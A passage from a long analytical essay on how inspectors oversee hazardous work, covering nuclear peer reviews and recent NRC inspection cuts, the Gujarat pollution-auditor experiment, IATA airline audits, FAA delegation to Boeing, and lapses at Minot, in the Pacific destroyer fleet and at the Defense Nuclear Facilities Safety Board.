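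Peers' main advantage over government inspectors is that they know the work well. An operator who runs a similar control room can recognise sloppy practice that breaks no rule. However, peers have a reason to be lenient with each other because the people they evaluate may later evaluate them. The shared risk of an accident gives them a reason to be strict, as long as they consider it when choosing a grade. Borrowed staff might also be lenient when grading a prospective employer.

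### Peers across borders

The world's nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. INPO runs the Atlanta centre, whose members include utilities in the United States, Canada, Romania, Mexico, South Africa, China and the United Arab Emirates. The full peer reviews at American plants are WANO reviews, which each plant gets about every four years. Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, WANO reviewed plants about every six years.

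WANO can bring in people who have seen the same job done differently in another country and who are less likely to go on to work for the host. But its members do not share an insurer, regulator or electorate, so a WANO team cannot count on a bad report raising the operator's premium, or on the national regulator being ready to act if the operator does nothing. The company that owned the Fukushima plant was a WANO member when the tsunami struck.

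### What the industry's record can show

American plants perform far better than they did when INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns, or *scrams*, a year. By 2007, INPO reported, median output was above 91 per cent and most plants had no automatic scrams in a year. Workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

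Gains since then have been smaller, as one would expect from such a high base. At the end of 2024 the median plant was available to produce more than 93 per cent of its maximum output, though this measure differs slightly from the earlier one. Scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO and the utilities acted to reverse the trend.

These figures cannot show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since INPO was founded, so there are no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and owners closed several troubled plants, which raised the average. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked the break-up of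 electricity monopolies and the merging of nuclear owners to a rise of about 10 per cent in operating performance. They could estimate this because states deregulated at different times and some did not deregulate.

The measures are also better indicators of reliability than of hidden failures. A plant can raise its output by refuelling faster, and the number of scrams falls when operators test the shutdown system less often. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors noticed the corrosion that workers found in 2002 in the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

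Even so, INPO probably did some good. Its teams visit every plant, their criticisms reach the person in charge, and utilities have kept paying for the inspections for more than forty years. But utilities also value INPO's training, shared equipment data and advice, which would be useful even if its grades had no effect.

### Government inspectors who stay

The NRC usually keeps two *resident inspectors* at each nuclear plant. They are government employees who have an office on the site and can enter almost any part of it at any hour. NRC rules forbid the operator to warn staff that an inspector is coming. Specialists from regional offices also carry out scheduled inspections of areas such as fire protection and cybersecurity. According to *Fewer nuke plant inspections considered*, a 2019 report in the local Calvert Recorder, the two-reactor Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland received about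 4,500 hours of NRC inspection in 2018.

The nuclear industry pays for nearly all of this inspection work, because Congress requires the NRC to recover most of its budget in fees. The utility cannot refuse to pay, choose its inspectors or replace them. A resident inspector can still grow close to the people he sees every day, as Rickover feared his representatives would. The NRC limits this by moving residents to another site after at most seven years. It also needs enough residents, and it reported that seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent of planned staffing in 2025, an improvement on earlier years.

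A government can also weaken its own inspectors. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to become more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to overhaul its rules. On 25 March 2026 its commissioners approved a smaller inspection programme. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the reduction in routine inspection hours at 38 per cent, which includes cuts made in 2025 and cuts to security inspections that were then only proposed.

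The cuts to inspection hours are largest for the controls that plants use least. Nilsen (2026) reported in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* that an internal NRC document written before the vote proposed cutting hours by 56 per cent for emergency preparedness, 48 per cent for security, 38 per cent for radiation protection and 30 per cent for reactor safety. Officials told her that the resident inspectors would not be affected.

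Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the cuts by saying that these programmes were mature and that inspections of them "don't yield a lot of findings". If that is because the programmes have few faults, inspectors' time is better spent elsewhere. But there could also be few findings because operators keep their emergency plans in order when they expect an inspection, or because the inspections check too little to find the faults. To tell these explanations apart, the NRC would need to test the same controls more thoroughly at a few plants, or reduce inspections at some plants before others. It has instead changed the programme for the whole fleet, so it has no unchanged plants to compare against.

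The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners also changed how inspectors screen out minor problems. If the new screen excludes more problems, the number of findings will fall even if the plants stay the same. Anyone who uses the lower count to justify further cuts will be mistaking the effect of the rule for an improvement in safety.

In January, in another *Staff Requirements* (2026) memorandum, the commissioners had decided that a finding of low to moderate significance would no longer count towards a plant's overall rating if the operator had discovered the problem. Inspectors still check that the operator has fixed it. This gives operators a reason to look for hidden failures, since such a fault counts against the plant only if the NRC finds it first. The same memorandum made it harder for several findings of that significance to add up to a worse rating, although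 several modest faults at one plant may have a common cause.

Some checks are moving from the government to the plants. The NRC has led exercises in which a mock attacking force tests a plant's guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading them by 2028. Each plant's operator will then run the exercises that test its own guards, and NRC inspectors will observe.

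The NRC also has fewer people. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told senators in May 2026 that it had cut oversight by about $9 million and 40 full-time posts, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that the commissioners want to train regional inspectors to also work on licensing. Commissioner Bradley Crowell worries that the agency has lost its most experienced people and will replace them with interns and fellows, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Rebuilding that experience would take much longer than restoring inspection hours.

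The regulator's independence is also less secure. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner who had previously chaired the agency, and the White House budget office can now review the NRC's safety rules. Allison Macfarlane, another former chair, told Nilsen that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. The NRC says it is preserving strong, independent oversight. In what seems a fair assessment, an NRC employee who criticised the cuts did not expect them to lead to a major accident but thought that inspectors would miss things.

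### Auditors whom the inspected firm hires

A government short of inspectors can make firms hire private ones. Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, requires many polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Until 2015 each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. An auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the client to a more lenient auditor.

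In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report an experiment that tested a change to this market. They randomly chose 233 of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to be audited under new rules for two years, while the rest kept the existing rules.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so neither side could choose the other. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Engineers then measured pollution again at a random fifth of the places where auditors had taken readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

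Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, whereas independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported chimney smoke more truthfully at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them, and kept misreporting it at the factories that had hired them. So the misreporting seems to have come from how the auditors were hired and paid, rather than from dishonesty or incompetence among Gujarat's auditors.

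An auditor's choice resembles the cook's. Suppose keeping a client is worth V to the auditor, a second measurement exposes a false report with probability b, and exposure costs the auditor P. Lying stops paying when:

b × P > V

If an auditor gains 100 from a false report and one report in five gets a second measurement, the penalty for a false report must exceed 500 to deter it. Assigning auditors at random makes the gain much smaller, because next year's work no longer depends on pleasing this year's factory, so a modest penalty is enough. A factory could still offer a bribe, which is one reason to keep the second measurements even when the factory no longer chooses its auditor.

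Pollution also fell at the factories under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the state's pollution regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violators. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audit scheme.

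The experiment is the strongest evidence in this field on how to pay inspectors, because it assigned factories to the different rules at random. But it changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment of auditors, central payment or second measurements mattered most. It also concerned pollution, which an engineer can measure with a probe in an afternoon. A second visit is a much weaker check on whether an emergency plan is good enough, because two honest auditors may disagree. The same conflict of interest exists outside pollution auditing. AI developers, for example, still mostly choose their own outside evaluators.

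### The airlines' audit

Airlines that sold seats on each other's flights were auditing one another, often several times a year and against different standards. In 2003 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, introduced the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), a common audit whose results partner airlines could share.

Auditors check an airline against standards for flying, maintenance, cabin and ground operations, cargo and security. The airline must correct every finding before IATA adds it to a public register. Registration lasts two years, and the airline must pass another audit to renew it. Since the late 2000s, airlines have had to be on the register to belong to IATA. For most of the programme's history, each airline hired one of a few audit companies approved by IATA, which resembles Gujarat's old system. But IATA wrote the standards, trained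 the auditors and reviewed their reports, so a company that passed every airline risked losing its approval and, with it, all its airline clients.

Registered airlines have a lower accident rate. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic cut air traffic, IATA counted 0.92 accidents per million flights for registered airlines and 1.63 for the rest. From 2014 to 2018 the rates were 1.03 and 2.71. Most of these accidents were not fatal, and fatal accidents alone would be too few to compare.

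A single year is still a small sample. The 2019 rates imply about 30 accidents at registered airlines and 23 at the others. If the two groups had been equally safe, a gap in rates at least as large as the one in 2019 would have arisen by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The five-year gap is much harder to explain by chance.

The difference in accident rates between registered and unregistered airlines is easier to explain by selection than by the audit itself. Airlines apply for the audit, so those that expect to fail can stay away. Unregistered airlines are more likely to be small, to fly older aircraft into poorly equipped airports and to come from countries with weak regulators. They might have more accidents even if the audit did nothing. IATA's comparison is therefore more useful as a guide for passengers, who may reasonably prefer a registered airline, than as a measure of what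 the audit achieves.

Researchers could learn more by following the same airlines before and after they joined, or by comparing airlines that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. Even then, an airline might have joined because new managers were already improving safety. A trial like Gujarat's that randomly chose which airlines were audited and who sent the auditor would avoid both difficulties, but IATA would have to make some willing airlines wait.

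### Delegated oversight at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, must approve every airliner design and every new aircraft. For decades it has relied on industry employees for part of this work, because an aircraft company has far more specialists than the government. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that the FAA would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion more a year to do all the work itself.

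The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once individually appointed the company engineers who acted on its behalf, and they dealt directly with its staff. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the FAA authorises the company itself to run a unit of employees who approve designs and aircraft for the regulator. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of a little over 40 people oversaw them. The members kept their Boeing salaries and reported to Boeing managers. In the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, by contrast, Admiral Rickover had kept his representatives in contractors' plants on his own payroll.

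The 737 MAX tested this arrangement. Boeing had fitted the aircraft with software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the tail much further, but a single faulty sensor could still trigger it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

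By late 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX back to Boeing. An investigation published in 2020 by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of problems and not passed them on. In a survey Boeing carried out in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

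The share of plans handed back proves little by itself, because the FAA also delegated most of the work on airliners with good safety records. It is also unclear whether FAA engineers would have caught the fault. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a government inspector given the same false information might have approved it too. But delegation is supposed to give the regulator access to what company staff know, and in this case somebody inside Boeing had the right information and it did not reach the FAA.

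In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each member of the company units that do certification work on the agency's behalf, gave members direct access to FAA advisers and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect members' pay and layoff ranking.

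By then there had been another accident. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, a *door plug*, filled an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. All 177 people aboard survived. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier's crew could repair some rivets, and nobody had recorded that it was opened.

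Boeing's procedures required an inspection after such a job, but the record of the job prompted that inspection. Without a record, neither Boeing's inspectors nor the employees who certified the aircraft for the FAA had any reason to look behind the panel. SUBSAFE's rules for reopening certified equipment address the same danger, though they also depend on the person doing the work to ask for permission. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision. It also criticised the FAA, which had found repeated problems with how Boeing recorded the removal of parts but had not got them fixed.

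After the accident, the FAA spent six weeks examining production of the 737 MAX. The *New York Times* reported in March 2024 that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks, and that Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselages, had failed 7 of 13. The auditors did not choose the checks at random, so these results do not give a failure rate for the whole factory. Still, delegated oversight had been in force there throughout. The FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, told senators that the agency had relied too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspection. The FAA sent more inspectors to the factories and limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month.

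The FAA has since returned some authority to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed the company's delegation for three years from June, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 a month. It had taken back the final approval of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and of each 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025 it let Boeing's employees approve some of them again, alternating weekly with its own inspectors. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production.

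Earlier that month, the FAA had proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the authorised unit had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The law against interference had then been in force for about three years. The proposed fine was small for a company with about $66 billion in revenue in 2024.

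Alternating weeks lets the FAA compare the faults its inspectors find with those Boeing's employees find, which it could not do before 2019. If the inspectors regularly find more, the employees are either missing faults or not reporting them. The comparison is fair only if Boeing cannot choose which aircraft to present in which week. The FAA could strengthen it by having its inspectors re-examine a random sample of the aircraft that Boeing's employees have passed, as the engineers in Gujarat did with the auditors' readings.

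## What leaders must do for findings to matter

The FAA's inspectors repeatedly reported Boeing's poor record-keeping without getting it fixed. A *finding* is a departure from a requirement that an inspector has recorded, and *closure* is the verified correction of a finding. Inspectors can produce findings alone, but closure usually takes money, staff or a delay, which managers control.

### From finding to closure

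Suppose the fire officer finds that the latch on the kitchen door has rusted solid. He records the fault and names the restaurant's manager as the person who must fix it, because the cook can't pay for a locksmith. They agree on a date, and until then the manager keeps someone by the door whenever the ovens are on. The officer then comes back and tries the latch himself. If the date passes without a repair, he reports the fault to the company that owns the restaurant, and after that to the town hall, which can shut the kitchen.

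The wait for a repair adds to the time the control is out of action. If repairs take an average time R after the test that reveals the fault, the average chance of a dead latch rises from λT/2 to about:

λ × (T/2 + R)

With a failure rate of λ = 0.1 a year and yearly tests, the latch is out of action 5 per cent of the time if the manager repairs it at once, and 10 per cent if he takes six months. If he still takes six months, testing twice a year lowers the figure only to 7.5 per cent. The manager could therefore improve safety more by repairing the latch promptly than the town could by sending the officer twice as often. While the latch awaits repair, a known fault is less dangerous than a hidden one only if somebody actually stands by the door.

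A finding also needs an owner senior enough to correct its cause. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, a fitter could repair any of the bad joints found on USS Thresher. Those joints implied that some of the untested ones were also bad, but only someone with the authority to delay the submarine could act on that. The yard did not report the test results to the Bureau of Ships, so nobody above the yard's managers could deal with the problem.

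Deadlines slip easily when the person who has to meet them can also extend them. NASA's booster manager imposed a constraint on shuttle launches, then waived it six times. The submarine programme gives managers a reason to resolve findings on time. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy's approval for sea trials depends partly on the status of the auditors' findings, so a programme manager who ignores a finding risks delaying his own boat.

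Managers can close a finding on paper before the fault is fixed. NASA's tracking staff marked the O-ring problem closed while engineers were still looking for a remedy. An inspector who examined the joint rather than the form would have seen that the problem remained. If the fault is a habit, such as wedging a door open, one return visit is little evidence that it has stopped, so the inspector has to check again some months later.

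Escalating a finding is hard for inspectors because they have to go on working with the manager they complain about. An organisation can make escalation automatic, so that any serious finding 30 days overdue goes to a more senior leader whether or not the inspector asks. That leader must then fund the fix, accept the delay, or sign a statement that the risk is tolerable. If the leader does nothing, the finding stays open and everyone below learns that deadlines are not enforced. Escalating further helps only if someone higher up will act.

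Leaders can track whether findings are being fixed with two figures, the number of open findings and the age of the oldest. The number open equals the number arriving each month multiplied by the average months to close. If 20 arrive each month and each takes six months to close, 120 will be open. A rising total may mean that inspectors are finding more or that managers are fixing less, but a serious finding that has been open for two years is a problem in either case.

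### What the submarine programme asks of its leaders

SUBSAFE's division of powers would not survive long if the admirals above it lost interest, so the Navy gives them duties in the programme. Sullivan described an oversight committee made up entirely of admirals, from the directorates that design, build and maintain submarines and from the Navy's supply organisation. A second group, which includes admirals and senior civilians, decides what the programme covers and approves or rejects changes to its policy. The programme's directors in the shipyards and the fleet meet twice a year to discuss problems.

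Many designers and senior managers from the Navy and its contractors routinely go on the sea trials of new or overhauled submarines, so anyone who has accepted a doubtful weld has a personal reason to reconsider.

But having managers aboard did not save Thresher. In *Combating the Curse of Complacency* (Taylor, 2018), Joseph Yurso, who was on watch at Portsmouth the day she was lost, recalls that contractors, shipyard employees and superintendents had competed for places on her last dive. Seventeen civilians died. People who want to ride in a boat presumably believe she is safe, and being aboard gives them no information that would correct that belief. The practice deters managers from knowingly letting an unsafe boat sail, which those at Portsmouth do not seem to have done.

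Duryea, an admiral who helped run submarine work, says in the slides *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Culture* that everyone in the programme, from new workers to three-star admirals, takes yearly training and must pass an exam on it. Sullivan said that trainees watch a film about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. In 2011 the daughter of a Thresher crew member was the speaker at the yearly Thresher commemoration.

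The Navy repeats the training because memory fades as people retire. Sullivan argued in a later lecture that a safety culture usually begins with a disaster and that after "a couple generations of leadership" nobody in charge has lived through it. He concluded that complacency follows, and then another disaster (McKnight, 2019, *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety*). SUBSAFE's record fits his point about complacency, since its standards had slackened by the mid-1980s, about twenty years after Thresher. Duryea lists "short memories" among the programme's challenges, along with falling budgets and fraud.

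Auditors present their results at meetings that senior representatives attend, much as INPO's evaluators report to a utility's chief executive in person. The results also affect outside firms, which may work aboard submarines only if they are on a list the Navy publishes each year. The Navy audits each firm every two years and keeps it on the list only if the results are satisfactory. It wrote these rules after 1996, when the submarine yards had more work than they could handle and it needed to bring in outside firms.

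Nobody has tested these practices separately, so we don't know, for example, whether recording the hull changes what a welder does the following week.

### Visits by senior managers

Many hospitals send senior managers to the wards to see the work and hear about problems, hoping to show commitment to safety. Anita Tucker and Sara Singer (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, randomly selected 19 hospitals to run such a programme for 18 months in 56 work areas. Managers watched staff at work, asked them what needed improving, and were then meant to help fix it.

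On average, the programme lowered staff ratings of their areas' performance, compared with hospitals that did not run it. The exceptions were areas that began with easily solved problems, which Tucker and Singer think led to more action. Areas that began with the problems that were most valuable to solve did not improve. Results were also better where a senior manager was responsible for getting problems solved.

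The most likely explanation is that staff expect action when a manager asks about problems, and are more disappointed when nothing happens than if nobody had asked. But the study measured staff opinion, not harm to patients, and a programme that draws attention to faults could lower ratings without making care worse. Also, although the hospitals that ran the programme were chosen at random, the work areas chose their own ways of solving problems, so well-run areas may have been better both at fixing things and at everything else.

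*The Effect of Executive Walk Rounds on Nurse Safety Climate Attitudes* (Eric Thomas and colleagues, 2005), a smaller trial at one teaching hospital, had a partly similar result. Nurses' attitudes to safety were no better on average in units that executives visited. Nurses who had taken part in a visit were more positive than others, but they may have been more positive beforehand.

An inspection body in a hazardous industry should be careful with the advice to start with easy problems. If a plant has a squeaking door and a seized emergency pump, it can't put off repairing the pump just because the door is quicker to fix. The plant could have a separate, fast route for small repairs, so that staff see their reports lead to action while the engineers work on the pump.

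Studies linking management's commitment to accident rates far outnumber trials, and nearly all of them are correlational surveys. Researchers ask workers how seriously their managers take safety and compare the answers with injuries, which the same workers often report from memory. Someone who was recently hurt is likely to rate management's commitment lower because of the injury.

Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) pooled many of these studies in *Safety Climate and Injuries*. *Safety climate* means the workers' shared view of how much their organisation values safety, and perceived management commitment was the part of it that most robustly predicted injuries. However, past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Some of the correlation therefore comes from injuries affecting safety climate, so the figures can't be read as the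 effect of committed managers.

In an experiment reported in *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002), Dov Zohar gave line supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety, based on interviews with the workers. The supervisors' own managers saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety came before speed. Supervisors talked about safety more often, minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs, while supervisors who got no feedback did not change. The managers had a figure for each supervisor and acted on it, rather than only expressing commitment to safety. The experiment covered minor injuries in a single company, so it provides little evidence about disasters.

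### Six warheads at Minot

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fixed twelve cruise missiles under the wings of a B-52 bomber. The Air Force was retiring the missiles, and all should have carried dummy warheads, but the six under one wing carried nuclear ones. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, and the next day it flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. A ground crew there noticed the nuclear warheads about nine hours after it landed, and until then nobody had known for some 36 hours that they were missing.

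The rules required people to check the warheads at several points, from the storage bunker to the aircraft, but the Air Force's investigation found that they had skipped the checks or done only part of them. The bomber's radar navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the harmless ones. Four independent checks that each failed one time in a hundred would all fail together once in 100 million movements, but these checks failed together because everyone assumed that somebody else had looked.

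In *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, traced the incident to more than a decade of declining attention to nuclear weapons. Until 1992 the Air Force's bombers had belonged to Strategic Air Command, whose generals thought about nuclear weapons every day. The bombers then moved to organisations whose main business was conventional war. Fewer senior officers worked on the nuclear mission full time, and the people who handled the weapons came to feel that the Air Force no longer valued their work.

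In March 2008 the Pentagon discovered a second mistake. In 2006 the Air Force had shipped nose-cone parts for nuclear missiles to Taiwan instead of helicopter batteries. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, removed the Air Force's civilian head and its top general that June, and asked James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, to lead a wider review. Schlesinger's task force reported in September that the Air Force's commitment to the nuclear mission had declined dramatically and that little had been done about it until very recently.

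Both reports also found that inspections had weakened and covered less of the nuclear work than before. Inspection bodies seldom decide their own scope. The leaders who set it had shifted their attention to other matters, and narrower inspections gave them fewer reasons to return it to nuclear work. The NRC's recent cuts to inspections carry the same danger.

Both groups already knew the outcome, and attention is hard to measure, so they may have overstated how directly the generals' inattention led to what happened in the bunker. The Taiwan shipment is the best evidence that they were right, because different people made that mistake with different equipment under the same leadership. In 2009 the Air Force created a new command whose main job is nuclear weapons, which gave the mission a general who could focus almost entirely on it.

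### Expired certificates in the Pacific

Unlike the leaders at Minot ten years earlier, the US Navy's leaders in the Pacific knew in 2017 what was going wrong. On 17 June the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. On 21 August USS John S. McCain, another destroyer based in Japan, collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten died.

A Navy crew earns a *warfare certification* by demonstrating a particular skill, such as seamanship or air defence, and has to renew it. That September, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, told a House hearing that, according to the Navy's own records, 37 per cent of the certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017. The share was more than five times what the GAO had found in 2015, and most of the lapsed certifications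 were at least five months out of date.

Commanders had tolerated this because each decision made sense for the voyage at hand. Ships based in the United States had set periods for training between deployments, but ships in Japan did not, and demand for them was high. When a certification lapsed, a ship's superiors could approve a plan that described the risk and how the crew would manage it. Each approval made the next one easier, as had happened with the O-rings. The Navy's own *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) concluded that the risks had built up gradually, until the people involved no longer noticed that the system for judging a ship's readiness had stopped working.

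In 2015, the GAO warned about the strain on ships based overseas and recommended that the Navy assess the long-term risks. The Pentagon agreed, but nobody enforced a deadline, and the Navy still had not completed the assessment when the ships collided two years later.

The lapsed certifications may not have caused the collisions. Investigators blamed poor watchkeeping and tired crews. On the McCain, they also blamed confusion over which console was steering the ship, partly because some of the sailors on the bridge had not trained properly on that equipment. A crew may still be competent after its certificate expires, or forget what it learned before then, and no one has shown that ships with more lapsed certificates had more accidents. Still, the figure shows that a warning had reached people with the power to keep ships in port.

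Keeping the surface ships in port would have meant sending other ships instead, or an admiral telling his superiors that a patrol was not going to happen. A submarine that misses a SUBSAFE inspection can lose permission to dive, and the Navy accepts the lost time. The surface fleet had a similar measurement but attached no similar consequence to it. After the collisions, the Navy set up a separate group in Japan to oversee the training and certification of ships based there, which gave the commanders who needed those ships at sea less say in whether they sailed.

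### When the inspection body needs support

Leaders can also neglect the inspectors themselves. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, after revelations about dangerous conditions at the plants that made America's nuclear weapons. The NRC does not generally regulate those plants. The Department of Energy both owns them and sets their safety rules, so *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a department presentation, describes the Energy Secretary as both operator and regulator. The board examines the plants from outside and advises the Secretary.

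The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can't stop work or impose a fine. Its strongest tool is a formal recommendation, which the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject. If the Secretary accepts it, the department has to write a plan and carry it out. Because the Secretary can also reject it, as the department did with a 2019 recommendation on the tritium plants at Savannah River in South Carolina, the board's influence depends on its standing, its access to the plants and the attention of Congress.

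By law the board has five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, and needs three for a quorum. It has not had all five since before the pandemic (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). It lost its quorum in October 2023, regained it when Patricia Lee joined in September 2024, and lost it again when the chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, left on 18 October 2025 at the end of his second term. That left Lee as the only member, with a term that runs to October 2027 (*DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, Nuclear News, 2025). The board had a quorum for about five of the 37 months from October 2023 to November 2026.

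The dates of these vacancies were known in advance. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a law passed for the 2020 fiscal year bars members in most cases from staying on after their terms end. The rule stops a president from relying on members whose terms have expired instead of nominating new ones, but if he nominates nobody, the seat is left empty.

Before he left, Summers delegated limited powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the department. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the technical staff continued their reviews, including one of the plutonium plant at Los Alamos. However, The Spokesman-Review, citing the GAO, reported in October 2025 that the board could offer essentially only non-binding advice after a year without a quorum, a period that ended in January 2026.

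The department then became less cooperative. In a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright on 29 April, the DNFSB (2026) reported that seven of its requirements for reports and follow-up work had gone unanswered since January. Some officials had used the empty seats as a reason to ignore the remaining staff, telling the board that they need not reply because it lacked a quorum. The board disagreed because the law requiring the department to cooperate does not mention a quorum.

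The department had also withdrawn access the board's staff had held for years, including to databases at the Nevada test site and a regular safety call between weapons sites. In March it paused the board's review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas to consider whether the review was within the board's powers. The staff had already asked for 33 documents. Workers at Pantex assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, and stray current from a tester could be dangerous inside a weapon.

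The law requires that the board have access to whatever it "considers necessary". According to the letter, the Secretary may refuse access only to an individual who lacks a security clearance or has no need of the information. Officials nevertheless blacked out what they considered unrelated material and withheld some papers as drafts that might change. The department has an argument for this, since the board's remit covers only defence nuclear facilities and sites such as Nevada also do other work. Engineers may also be more guarded in what they write if inspectors read every draft. But if the department decides what is relevant, the inspected organisation is setting the scope of its own inspection.

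The board largely followed standard advice on how to escalate. Staff set dates for their requests, the April letter gave the Secretary 30 days, and when he did not reply, the DNFSB (2026) reported to Congress on 10 July. It listed eight outright refusals in six months and called its access problems the worst in its history. One refusal concerned the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex. Officials described the reviews as "intended strictly for internal purposes". By then the department had answered three of the board's reporting requirements, so cooperation had not stopped altogether.

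Meanwhile the department was changing the rules that the board checks it against. On 13 August it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its directives and cancelled four. The department presents the project as a move from following procedures to being accountable for results. In a letter of 20 November posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's acting inspector general to find out whether safety assessments had justified the changes and how far contractors had influenced them.

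In November the White House still had not nominated enough members to fill the board, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). The association campaigns on nuclear weapons and criticises the department, but the empty seats are on record. Neugeboren (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, that the board also lacked full access to the Nevada site.

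So far no one can trace an accident to the board's weakness, and it may be years before anyone could. In 2021, after an earlier dispute over access, Congress told the department and the board to write down how they would work together, and they signed an agreement in 2022. The board says the department is now breaking that agreement, which the board can enforce only by reporting to Congress again.

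## When passing the inspection becomes the aim

Officials at the Department of Energy limited what their inspectors could see, but an organisation can also mislead inspectors who have full access, sometimes without meaning to. A cook who knows that the fire officer always tests the door latch will oil it and may neglect the hinges. Staff can rehearse for the visit or falsify records, and inspectors can read the paperwork without ever opening the equipment. Both staff and inspectors can also become less careful because they expect someone else to catch errors.

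### Rehearsing for the visit

After a bomber mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads out of Minot in 2007, Larry Welch, a retired general, told the Senate that inspections of nuclear units had become "too thin" to show whether they were ready (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*). The Air Force made the inspections much tougher, but about three and a half years after the flight, the Defense Science Board was already advising it to inspect its bomber and missile units less often (Kristensen, *Defense Science Board*).

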